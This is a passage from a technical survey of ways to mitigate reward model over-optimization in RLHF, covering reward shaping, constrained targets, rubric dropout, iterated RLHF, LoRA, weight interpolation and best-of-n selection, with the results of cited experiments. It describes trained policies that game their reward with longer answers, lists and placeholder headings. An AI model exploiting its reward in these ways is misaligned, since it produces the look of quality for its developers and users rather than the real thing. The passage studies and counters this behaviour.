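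Bounding the reward also limits the KL divergence at which a policy trained with a KL penalty settles. The average reward starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so beyond 0.5/β nats the penalty would be larger than any possible gain in reward. With β = 0.1, the limit is 5 nats. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which gives a limit of 100 nats, far too high to protect quality by itself. The formula doesn't change the ranking of responses, so an exploit that scored highest before still does, and best-of-n picks the same response.

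They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch under several rewards, then had a language model compare the results with the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. The win rates, in percent and corrected for length, were:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0 |
| Quality score from a reward model that scores length separately (ODIN) | 0.0 |
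| Logarithm of a PAR-like reward, with no lower limit | 47.6 |
| Score from a reward model that averages the weights of five others (WARM) | 60.7 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by its running minimum and maximum (Minmax) | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

Clipping may have failed because its upper limit rose with the policy's average score. ODIN is meant to remove length bias, but average length still quadrupled. The comparison was harsh because the KL penalty was so weak that training on the raw score destroyed the policy. In separate runs, a stronger penalty and a fixed ceiling on the raw score each raised the win rate.

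Differences late in training matter more for a team that can't tell when performance peaks. When Fu and colleagues continued training with the three best methods for a second epoch, the win rates of WARM and Minmax declined, while PAR's stayed fairly level. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint, and its main benefit was a longer period in which any checkpoint was good. The shaped reward leveled off during that period, so Fu and colleagues suggest using the plateau as a signal to stop.

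This tolerance depends on the training algorithm. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make the critic unstable. In some of the runs on raw scores, the proxy reward eventually collapsed, which is a training failure rather than over-optimization. PAR prevented those collapses. It helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. When GRPO trained Llama-3.1-8B on the raw score, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, losing nearly all of the gain over the supervised model. With PAR, the win rate still fell to about 62%.

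GRPO may also undo part of PAR's leveling, because it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. If PAR squeezes a group of rewards into the range from 0.98 to 0.99, this division spreads them out again.

### Holding each reward at a target

A team that knows the proxy reward at which quality peaks can train toward that value and hold the policy there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this value the proxy point. Their method is meant for rewards with several components, each of which may stop tracking quality at a different level. In the version that did best, training minimizes the KL divergence from the reference model while keeping every component at its own target:

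minimize KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[rᵢ] = θᵢ for each component i

The program adjusts each component's weight throughout training, raising it while the component's average score is below its target and lowering it while the score is above. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

For a single reward, this gives the same reweighted reference model as an ordinary KL penalty, but the program computes β from the target. In the length example, a target average length of 2 gives β = 0.5. The policy then settles at the peak, provided the target is right.

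Finding the target requires measuring true quality repeatedly. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured word overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other automatic metrics as a stand-in for true quality. They ran PPO ten times without a KL penalty, measured quality throughout, and fitted a surface to find the pair of component scores where quality was highest. These scores differed from the targets they got by studying each component alone, because the components were correlated.

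The constrained method gave better final quality than PPO with tuned fixed weights, and was more stable when both trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high also reduced quality. A 10% error is large here because the intent score ranged only from roughly 0.44 to 0.50 in the runs used to find the targets.

A second version searches for the targets within one run. It trains toward a candidate pair, measures quality, and uses the result to choose the next pair. This took far less compute than ten separate runs, but the search sometimes settled on a pair that was only locally best. This version still needed the true-quality metric, which for a real assistant would mean pausing training to collect human ratings.

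*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model, and again found the target by running PPO without a penalty and comparing its results with a gold model. Constraints therefore remove the need to stop at the right step, but the team must first find the peak.

### Changing the rubric during training

Many recent systems take their reward from a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language-model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way with GRPO. A weaker judge provided the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge graded the policy on separate benchmarks. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked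 around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising. Responses late in training were mostly headings and placeholder lists.

Their remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every step. All responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's scores, in percent, were:

| Task | Criteria dropped | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
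|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Comparing the best checkpoints would have shown almost no benefit from dropping half of the criteria. On science questions, performance fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 with all the criteria, and a still large 16.4 points with half of them dropped. The advantage persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the runs to two epochs, though they had only one run per condition.

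The method slows exploitation but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Over many steps, each criterion keeps roughly its old weight, so a trick that earns reward under the full rubric still earns it on average. The reward becomes less regular, especially if the trick satisfies only one criterion. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria require the same thing and the program drops each independently with probability one half, it drops all three together only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time, which further improved quality late in training.

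A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the base model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so their curves may understate the decline.

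### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Ensembles, limits and dropout use only the information the reward model already has. Iterated RLHF adds new information by having people compare the current policy's responses in each round. The team then retrains the reward model before optimizing again.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions per round, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps against a much smaller reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL by the fourth round. The gap between proxy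 and gold scores shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimization remained.

Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, partly because it had more data. Fresh data probably helped too, because reward models trained on only the latest comparisons also gave better results than the first round, with no more data. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on an equally large set of comparisons from the original policy, which would have separated the two effects more cleanly.

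The policy each round starts from matters as much as the data. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's final weights over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Prolonged training had made their responses less varied, which limited how much later rounds could improve them. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but didn't recover the runs that had over-optimized most.

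Restarting also makes stopping late less harmful in every round except the last. If an early round goes past its peak, the team discards that policy but keeps the comparisons of its responses, which can help train the next reward model to penalize the exploits. These comparisons are less useful if the policy has collapsed so far that both responses in a pair are bad in the same way. No later round can correct the last one, so the team still has to choose carefully when to stop it.

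## Restricting how much of the model can change

A team can also restrict training to a small part of the model. The most common way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which teams mostly use to save memory. A small adapter might also have too little capacity to learn the reward model's errors, in which case training for too long would do less harm.

### How LoRA works

A language model does most of its computation by multiplying vectors by large weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

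W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W is 4096 by 4096 and the rank r is 8, then B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096. Together, B and A contain 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% as many as the 16.8 million in W. The constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model.

The matrix A compresses each input of 4,096 numbers into 8, and B turns those 8 into a correction to the output. The rank therefore limits how many independent directions the correction has, but not how large it can be.

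### Early evidence from PPO

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation...*, used PPO to train rank-8 adapters on LLaMA 7B, changing about 0.2% of its parameters. They started from the supervised model released with AlpacaFarm, an open toolkit for testing RLHF methods. Language-model judges compared the trained model's answers with those from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

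The supervised model won 37.0% of comparisons. After 100 steps, LoRA without a KL penalty won 48.2%. With a standard KL penalty, it won 46.7% or 47.5%, depending on the KL estimator. AlpacaFarm's PPO model, trained with a KL penalty but without LoRA, won 46.7%.

Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA already keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the penalty adds little. They couldn't test this properly because they lacked the hardware for the control, full tuning without a penalty. The penalty may instead have been unnecessary because the runs were so short. Gao and colleagues, who didn't use LoRA, had also found that a penalty worked no better than early stopping.

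The timing of the peak doesn't show a benefit from LoRA either, because it falls well inside the range for full tuning. With LoRA, win rates rose until about step 100 and then leveled off. AlpacaFarm reported that full tuning did best between 20 and 80 steps, which is equivalent to 40 to 160 steps in the LoRA runs because one AlpacaFarm step corresponds to two of theirs.

With LoRA, Sun and colleagues found that win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The best results came at about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token response.

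One result does suggest that the LoRA policies had drifted less. When the models wrote short biographies, 34.5% of the claims by AlpacaFarm's fully tuned model were accurate, compared with 39.4% for the closest LoRA equivalent and 39.7% for the supervised model. The fully tuned model also made more claims per biography, 37 against 27 for the LoRA model. The comparison includes only one fully tuned model, a released checkpoint, so the difference may have other causes.

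### Why a small adapter can change behavior a lot

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. Each method used its best learning rate.

The explanation is that reinforcement learning supplies very little information. If attempts at a problem are marked only right or wrong, each provides at most one bit. One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had about 3 million parameters, far more than it needed to store that information.

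The same reasoning applies to preference training. Sun and colleagues' 100 steps used about 25,600 scored responses. Even if every score supplied 10 bits, the total would be 256,000 bits, and their adapters had millions of parameters. The exploits described in earlier sections, such as writing longer answers or turning everything into a list, are also simple habits, so an adapter with very little capacity could still learn them even though it might fail to memorize quirks tied to individual prompts.

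Later work mostly supports the finding that small adapters are enough. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter trained on long reasoning problems reached 97.8% of full tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition with 1.3% of the trainable parameters. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the adapter's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the change, fell during reinforcement learning at every learning rate tested. If training uses only a few of the available directions, removing some of the others won't restrain it much.

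**Rank and KL divergence.** A low rank doesn't put a limit on KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives a certain one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. A rank-1 adapter adds an amount s to that answer's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability:

| Added to the logit (s) | Probability of the answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 96% | 6.4 |

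The adapter has rank 1 in every row. To go from the second row to the third, training only has to make the numbers in A and B about 41% larger, which doubles their product.

Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with their rank-8 adapters. When they rewarded the policy for increasing its KL divergence, it moved beyond 0.16 nats per token, where even the proxy reward leveled off or fell. Setting α, which scales the adapter's correction, to 1 instead of 64 at the same rank lowered the win rate by about 6 points.

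*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on KL divergence for a single-layer network. The bound grows with the adapter rank, the learning rate and the number of steps, so it doesn't guarantee that KL divergence stays small over a long run.

The bound is also weak evidence that rank controls drift. The paper attributes the effect to a factor of √r, but that factor is unnecessary in the proof because a matrix can lengthen a vector by at most its largest stretch factor, whatever its rank. Without the √r, rank affects the bound only through the size of the adapter's initial matrices. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, raising the rank from 4 to 128 then increases the main quantity in the bound by about 30%, while doubling the number of steps at least doubles it.

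### Adapter size, model size and learning rate

An 8-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 adapter still has all its original knowledge and skills, and the adapter only changes how it uses them. Findings about model size therefore aren't evidence about adapter rank. This applies both to the finding that small models over-optimize sooner under DPO and to Gao and colleagues' finding that two policy sizes peaked at nearly the same KL.

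The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A team that switches to LoRA without raising the learning rate will therefore train more slowly, and may mistake the delay for protection against over-optimization.

Rottman and colleagues' main experiment has this problem. They trained Gemma-3-1B on school mathematics with GRPO for 300 steps, comparing rank-16 LoRA with full tuning. Without a KL penalty, full tuning's reward fell to zero, while LoRA's stayed just below 4. With a penalty, full tuning's reward ended at 3.0 and LoRA's hardly changed. The LoRA policies also had less than a tenth of the KL divergence of the fully tuned ones.

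This is close to the control that Sun and colleagues lacked, but both methods used the same learning rate, 0.000005. The result could mean that LoRA is more stable, or that this rate was too high for full tuning and low for LoRA. A full-tuning run at a tenth of that rate would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also used a single random seed. It rewarded correct answers and formatting, and a collapse in that reward is a training failure, not over-optimization.

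LoRA also moves the policy further per step as training continues, even at a constant learning rate. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B grows. A team that projects the KL divergence from a LoRA run's first steps may therefore reach its budget sooner than expected, and should update the projection as training continues.

### What happens when the rank varies

Rottman and colleagues also tested ranks from 4 to 128 on three small models. KL divergence grew with rank, and policies with ranks of 64 and above drifted about ten times as far as those with ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy barely changed, even at the higher ranks, so these runs can't show whether a low rank helps after the peak.

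Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found a sudden collapse at high rank. They trained Qwen 3 8B on hard mathematics problems for one epoch, using GRPO without a KL penalty:

| Rank | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3 |
| 4 | 79.3 |
| 8 | 78.1 |
| 16 | 76.2 |
| 32 | 77.3 |
| 64 | 73.1 |
| 128 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 2.3 |
| Full tuning | 77.3 |

Too much capacity can't fully explain why the rank-256 adapter collapsed, because full tuning changes more than ten times as many parameters and didn't collapse.

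An earlier abstract of *Structure Over Scale* suggested that high-rank adapters earn reward through degenerate solutions without coherent reasoning. The later version is more cautious. Reward came mainly from correct answers, so a policy with 4.7% accuracy earned little. With a batch size of 256, adapters of rank 64 and above stayed near zero accuracy throughout training, so they never learned the task and had no accuracy peak to train past.

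The collapse also depended on the training settings. At rank 64, accuracy was 73.1% with a batch size of 64, but 8.7% with a batch size of 128. Every rank used the same learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab, which chose the best learning rate for each rank, saw no such collapse with the same base model.

High-rank adapters may also use much less capacity than their rank suggests. In Kazakov and Javat's runs, raising the adapter rank from 8 to 256 increased the effective rank only from 4.7 to 18.

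**Over-optimization with LoRA.** Some of the DPO runs described earlier over-optimized even though they used LoRA, including Pipano and colleagues' four-epoch runs and Barla and colleagues' runs with rank-16 adapters on every linear layer. These experiments compared losses at a fixed adapter size, so they don't show whether performance would have declined faster with full fine-tuning.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO with ranks 16 and 64, but didn't include a full-tuning comparison because there wasn't enough memory.

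None of these studies varies the rank while measuring quality past its peak. A good test would use a gold reward model, tune the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, and train every policy until the gold score had clearly fallen. Plotting that score against KL divergence would show whether low rank makes the decline gentler or only delays it.

Until someone runs that test, a delay seems more likely. In Thinking Machines Lab's supervised experiments, adapters that ran out of capacity learned more slowly, but their loss didn't plateau. Preference training supplies so little information that even this slowdown may come long after the peak. A team using LoRA still needs a KL budget and a stopping rule, and should keep the KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model.

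LoRA makes it easier to recover from training too long. At two bytes per parameter, a 16-million-parameter adapter takes about 32 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model. This makes it practical to save a checkpoint every few steps and choose among them later. Switching the adapter off also restores the reference model, so measuring KL divergence doesn't require a second copy in memory.

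### Mixing the trained model with the reference

Weight interpolation reduces the change after training has finished. It takes a weighted average of the reference model's weights and the trained model's weights:

θ_mixed = (1 − η) · θ_ref + η · θ_trained

Setting η = 0 gives the reference model, and η = 1 gives the trained model. With LoRA, η multiplies the correction, so a team can apply it just by lowering α.

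In the length example from the first section, quality peaks when the average length has risen by 2 standard deviations, and the whole gain is gone if training continues until the rise reaches 4. If length changes in proportion to η, mixing the two models equally brings the rise back to 2 and recovers the full gain. Any η between 0.3 and 0.7 recovers at least 84% of the gain, so η doesn't have to be exact.

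Real models may not behave this neatly, because their outputs aren't a linear function of their weights. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) tested interpolation as part of a larger method on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained two policies from the same starting model on the same prompts in different orders, then combined the two changes in weights using a spherical average. This kept the combined change as large as the originals, whereas an ordinary average would have shrunk it to about 71% of their size because the changes were almost at right angles. They then interpolated between the combined policy and the starting model.

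At the same KL divergence, the interpolated models earned more reward than checkpoints from either training run. Longer training helped even at low KL if followed by interpolation with a smaller η. This suggests that training longer and then moving partway back could work better than stopping early.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears because the reported reward came from the proxy itself. Ramé and colleagues trained against the largest reward model available to them, so they had no larger one to use as a gold model, and they note that policies far from the initial one can exploit the reward model. Gao and colleagues' penalized runs also earned more proxy reward at a given KL, but their gold scores were no better.

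Side-by-side comparisons with other models give some independent support. The team repeated the procedure five times, starting each round from a mixture with η = 0.3. On a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better", the preference score against Mixtral, another open model, was 0.07 for a single policy trained without merging. It was 0.13 after the first round, 0.18 after the third and 0.17 after the fifth. The improvement is small, and it includes the effect of combining two policies. The trade-off between proxy reward and KL kept improving after the third round, but the preference scores did not.

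Wolf and colleagues' simulations did have a gold model, and there interpolating between rounds didn't rescue the policies that had over-optimized most.

### Choosing the mixture

The best mixture depends on what a team wants to preserve. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed pretrained models with their released instruction-tuned versions, so their results cover all of post-training. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, the best mixtures beat the instruction-tuned models by more than 4 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. These mixtures also recovered part of the pretrained models' calibration, so their confidence matched their accuracy better.

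Larger models scored best on knowledge tests when the instruction-tuned model made up about 0.4 to 0.5 of the mixture. But raising that share improved instruction following and reduced toxicity. Hu and colleagues found the best mixtures by comparing benchmark scores, so choosing a mixture for helpfulness would require a measure of helpfulness.

The proxy reward can't be used to choose η. In WARP it was highest near η = 1, so picking the mixture with the highest reward would undo the purpose of mixing. *GRIP* (2026) trains on a reward to learn a separate mixing weight for each part of each layer. The learned weights differed widely between layers, which suggests that one value for the whole model is a crude choice. But if the reward is flawed, the extra weights would give training another way to exploit it.

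A team that can collect only a few human comparisons could make four or five mixtures from one finished run and have people judge them on the same prompts. If even that is too many, it can lower η until the measured KL divergence fits the budget from its pilot runs. For small changes, KL grows roughly with η², so if the policy ended at 12.8 nats and the budget is 3.2, the team would start at η = 0.5. It still has to measure the mixture's KL, and the reliability of the budget depends on the quality judgments used to set it.

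## Best-of-n sampling and how to choose n

Best-of-n is the easiest method to undo after optimizing too far, because it doesn't change the model's weights. A team that has set n too high can lower it for the next request, and setting n to 1 restores the reference model. Optimization pressure also grows only with the logarithm of n. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, if the gain peaks at n = 16, doubling n to 32 reduces the gain by about 3%.

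The drawback is that every request takes more computation. With n = 16, the model writes 16 responses, the reward model scores them all, and the system throws 15 away. Going from 16 to 64 quadruples the computation and adds at most 1.4 nats of KL divergence. The extra computation gives some protection against over-optimizing the reward model, since developers won't reach n = 10,000 by accident. A server can generate the responses in parallel, but the user sees nothing until they are all complete. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live voice system whose developers ruled out best-of-n for these reasons.

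### Why there is a best n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far best-of-n can fall short of a good target policy on a single prompt. Their result uses two quantities from the analysis behind χPO: the coverage coefficient C, which is large when the target policy favors responses that the reference model rarely writes, and ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and we leave out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most about

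C/n + ε√n

The C/n part is the risk of drawing no good response. If the reference model answers correctly one time in five, a policy that is always correct has C = 5, and a few draws may contain no correct answer.

The ε√n part comes from the reward model's errors. Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model. The mean squared error on the responses it returns is therefore at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. Errors do the most damage when concentrated in rare responses. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of responses by 0.1 and scores the rest perfectly. Then ε is only 0.01, but a sample of 100 contains at least one overrated response 63% of the time.

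With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is 100:

| n | C/n | ε√n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An error of a factor of two in either direction makes little difference. At n = 10,000 the total equals the full quality scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. These are worst-case figures, and real quality is often better. But Huang and colleagues also proved that the loss does grow as ε√n for some problems.

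### Why one n doesn't suit every prompt

Both C and the reward model's error ε vary from prompt to prompt. In the example, the best n rises from 100 to 400 if C is eight times as large, but falls to 25 if ε is eight times as large instead. A team rarely knows either quantity, and even knowing both may not be enough to choose n. If the target policy never makes any response more than C times as likely as before, e^(−n/C) replaces C/n in the bound, and the best n in the example drops from 100 to about 27.

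The proxy reward doesn't help in choosing n, because the winner's average score rises with n whether the extra draws produce better answers or larger errors in the reward model's scores. This also limits methods that choose n automatically. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that draws responses one at a time, estimates the upper tail of their scores, and stops when another draw probably isn't worth the extra computation. This can save computation but doesn't prevent over-optimization. If the reward model greatly overrates a few responses, further draws look more worthwhile and the algorithm may continue.

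Drawing responses one at a time is also slow. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) points out that systems that generate responses in parallel rarely benefit from halving the computation if that doubles the user's wait.

### Limiting how much selection can favor one response

In ordinary best-of-n, increasing n both widens the search and increases reliance on the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate these two effects in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty behind χPO at inference instead of during training. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and n sets only the amount of computation.

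Suppose the model writes five responses with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the highest possible score is 1, and β = 0.1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find a cutoff. Each response's weight is its score minus the cutoff, divided by β, or zero if the score is below the cutoff. The cutoff (the "normalizer") must make the average weight equal 1. Here it is 0.55, which gives the top two responses weights of 1.5 and 3.5 and the others zero.
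2. Work out the largest weight any response could have. A perfect score of 1 would have a weight of (1 − 0.55)/0.1 = 4.5.
3. Draw new responses and consider them one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by 4.5. This is rejection sampling. Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if all n are rejected.

If the first five responses are typical of what the model writes, the results with enough draws are:

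| Score | Weight | Chance of acceptance | Share of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 33% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 78% | 70% |

Best-of-5 would always have returned the response that scored 0.9, and so would this algorithm with β at 0.04 or below. With β = 0.3, the algorithm returns that response only 45% of the time and sometimes returns even the one that scored 0.3.

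The largest weight limits how often the algorithm can return an exploit. In this example, no response can become more than 4.5 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes a worthless response once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model gives it a perfect score. The algorithm returns that response about 0.45% of the time, however large n is, whereas best-of-10,000 would return it almost every time.

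Huang and colleagues call the algorithm scaling-monotonic, meaning that for a fixed β, expected quality has a guaranteed floor no matter how large n gets. Expected quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above that floor.

The floor depends on β, so a team now has to choose β instead of n. Leaving out constants, the shortfall from the target policy is at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.0045 and the bound is 0.07. If β is four times too large or too small, the bound rises to 0.12. The best β depends on C and ε, which are as hard to know as before. Reaching the floor also takes at least a few hundred draws per prompt when β is this small.

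Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm mainly on problems with known answers, including GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They drew about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared it with best-of-n at n = 8,192. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the relative changes in accuracy compared with the reference model were:

| Task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
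|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST, the smallest | −12% | +4% |
| | ARMO-RM, the largest | +64% | +53% |
| MATH | OASST, the smallest | −20% | +10% |
| | ARMO-RM, the largest | +102% | +91% |

The algorithm prevented a loss when the reward model was poor, but gave up some of the gain when the reward model was good. The comparison also favors the algorithm, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but left n at 8,192. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n did about as well as the algorithm. The researchers expected this, because their theory predicts near-optimal results from best-of-n when answers are either right or wrong. They also tried open-ended chat, where the difference might be larger, but that test was too small and noisy to distinguish the methods.

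Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rate is often a better measure than average quality when people only compare pairs of responses. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor, and that the chi-squared method can do much worse.

They also propose a simpler safeguard, drawing n responses and picking one at random from the n/M with the highest scores. With M = 10 and n = 1,000, the pick comes from the top 100. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as in a single draw, so a larger n does no harm.

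In the first section's example of unfamiliar responses, where the top-scoring 1% are worthless, ordinary best-of-n peaks at a quality of 0.81 and then falls. With M = 10, quality settles at 0.85 as n grows. With M = 50, half of the top responses are worthless, and quality settles at 0.49, the reference model's average. M therefore needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when quality doesn't have to hold up at large n.

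### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses, but it returns one at random, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0, all n are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the five responses above, λ = 5 returns the top one 64% of the time and the bottom one 1% of the time. If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output approaches that of a policy trained to convergence with a KL penalty of 1/λ. Quality therefore levels off, though it may already have passed its peak.

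Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets n for each request to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so the average number of responses is μ + 1. If scores are first converted to percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. A team can therefore vary μ to preview how different KL penalties would affect quality, without training a policy for each. This preview doesn't include any extra drift from reinforcement learning.

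Khalaf and colleagues choose n, λ or μ with a procedure called HedgeTune. It takes a pool of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the setting where more optimization stops increasing the true reward. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses that sampling returns. λ should increase if higher-ranked responses tend to be better and decrease if they tend to be worse.

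HedgeTune works best when the true-reward curve has a single turning point. If the curve has several, the solution HedgeTune finds may be a minor peak or even a low point, so plotting the whole curve from the same scores is safer.

The true scores are needed only once, but Khalaf and colleagues used about 10 million of them, scoring 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts with a gold reward model. People could never rate that many. A team can save effort by having people rate mainly high-scoring responses, because best-of-n rarely returns anything else. At n = 16, 90% of the winners come from the top 13% of responses, and at n = 100, 90% come from the top 2.3%. Even then, the result is a single n for all prompts, which will be too large for some and too small for others.

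When the estimate is uncertain, saving computation is a good reason to choose a smaller n. If quality peaks at n = 16 and follows Gao and colleagues' formula, n = 8 keeps about 96% of the gain with half the computation, and n = 4 keeps 83% with a quarter.

In Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic test from the first section, when the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for n above about 50. With trained reward models, a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward without the later decline. In some runs the proxy was misleading throughout, and the best choice was λ = 0, which returns the reference model's own distribution.

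Soft selection helped less in a robotics experiment. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy generated up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects.

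Over all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect simulator. But results got worse on some groups of tasks. In one group that involved safety around people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

With 75 candidates, soft selection changed safe completion as follows:

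| Error in the simulator | Highest score | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The soft-selection figures for each type of error use the sharpness setting that did well for that type, and no single setting was best for all types. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of 4 points could be partly chance.

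Khattar and colleagues also tried reweighting safety and progress to suit the simulator's errors, following *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026). This helped on tasks around people, where safe completion reached 86% with 75 candidates. Over a wider set of tasks, it made little difference when the arm responded too strongly and made results worse when the arm responded too weakly.

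### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

InferenceTimePessimism and the top-n/M rule limit every response in the same way, whether or not it is familiar to the reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this too conservative and instead lower the scores of responses that look unfamiliar.

One method trains a small network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each response. The network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar kinds of text, so its error measures how unusual a response is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and returns the response with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts but no human labels.

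Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, up to n = 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, tested it on unfamiliar problems. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Task | Selection by | Peak | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
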